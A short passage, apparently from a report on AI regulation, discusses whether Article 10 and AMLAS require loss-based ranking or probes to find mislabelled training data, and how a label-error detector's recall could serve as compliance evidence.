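Neither Article 10 nor AMLAS prescribes loss rankings, probes or any other use of a model's internal signals. A developer could meet a requirement for accurate labels by having people read a random sample and correct the errors they find. Some might argue that "the best extent possible" in Article 10 will come to include ranking the data by loss, since this takes little compute and finds many errors that a sample would miss. Others could reply that a low loss doesn't prove a label is correct, and that deleting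 whatever a detector flags may make the data less representative, and Article 10 also requires representative data. If a developer offers a detector as evidence, the useful facts are its recall on real errors, measured with a random sample of what it didn't flag, and what people did with the examples it flagged.
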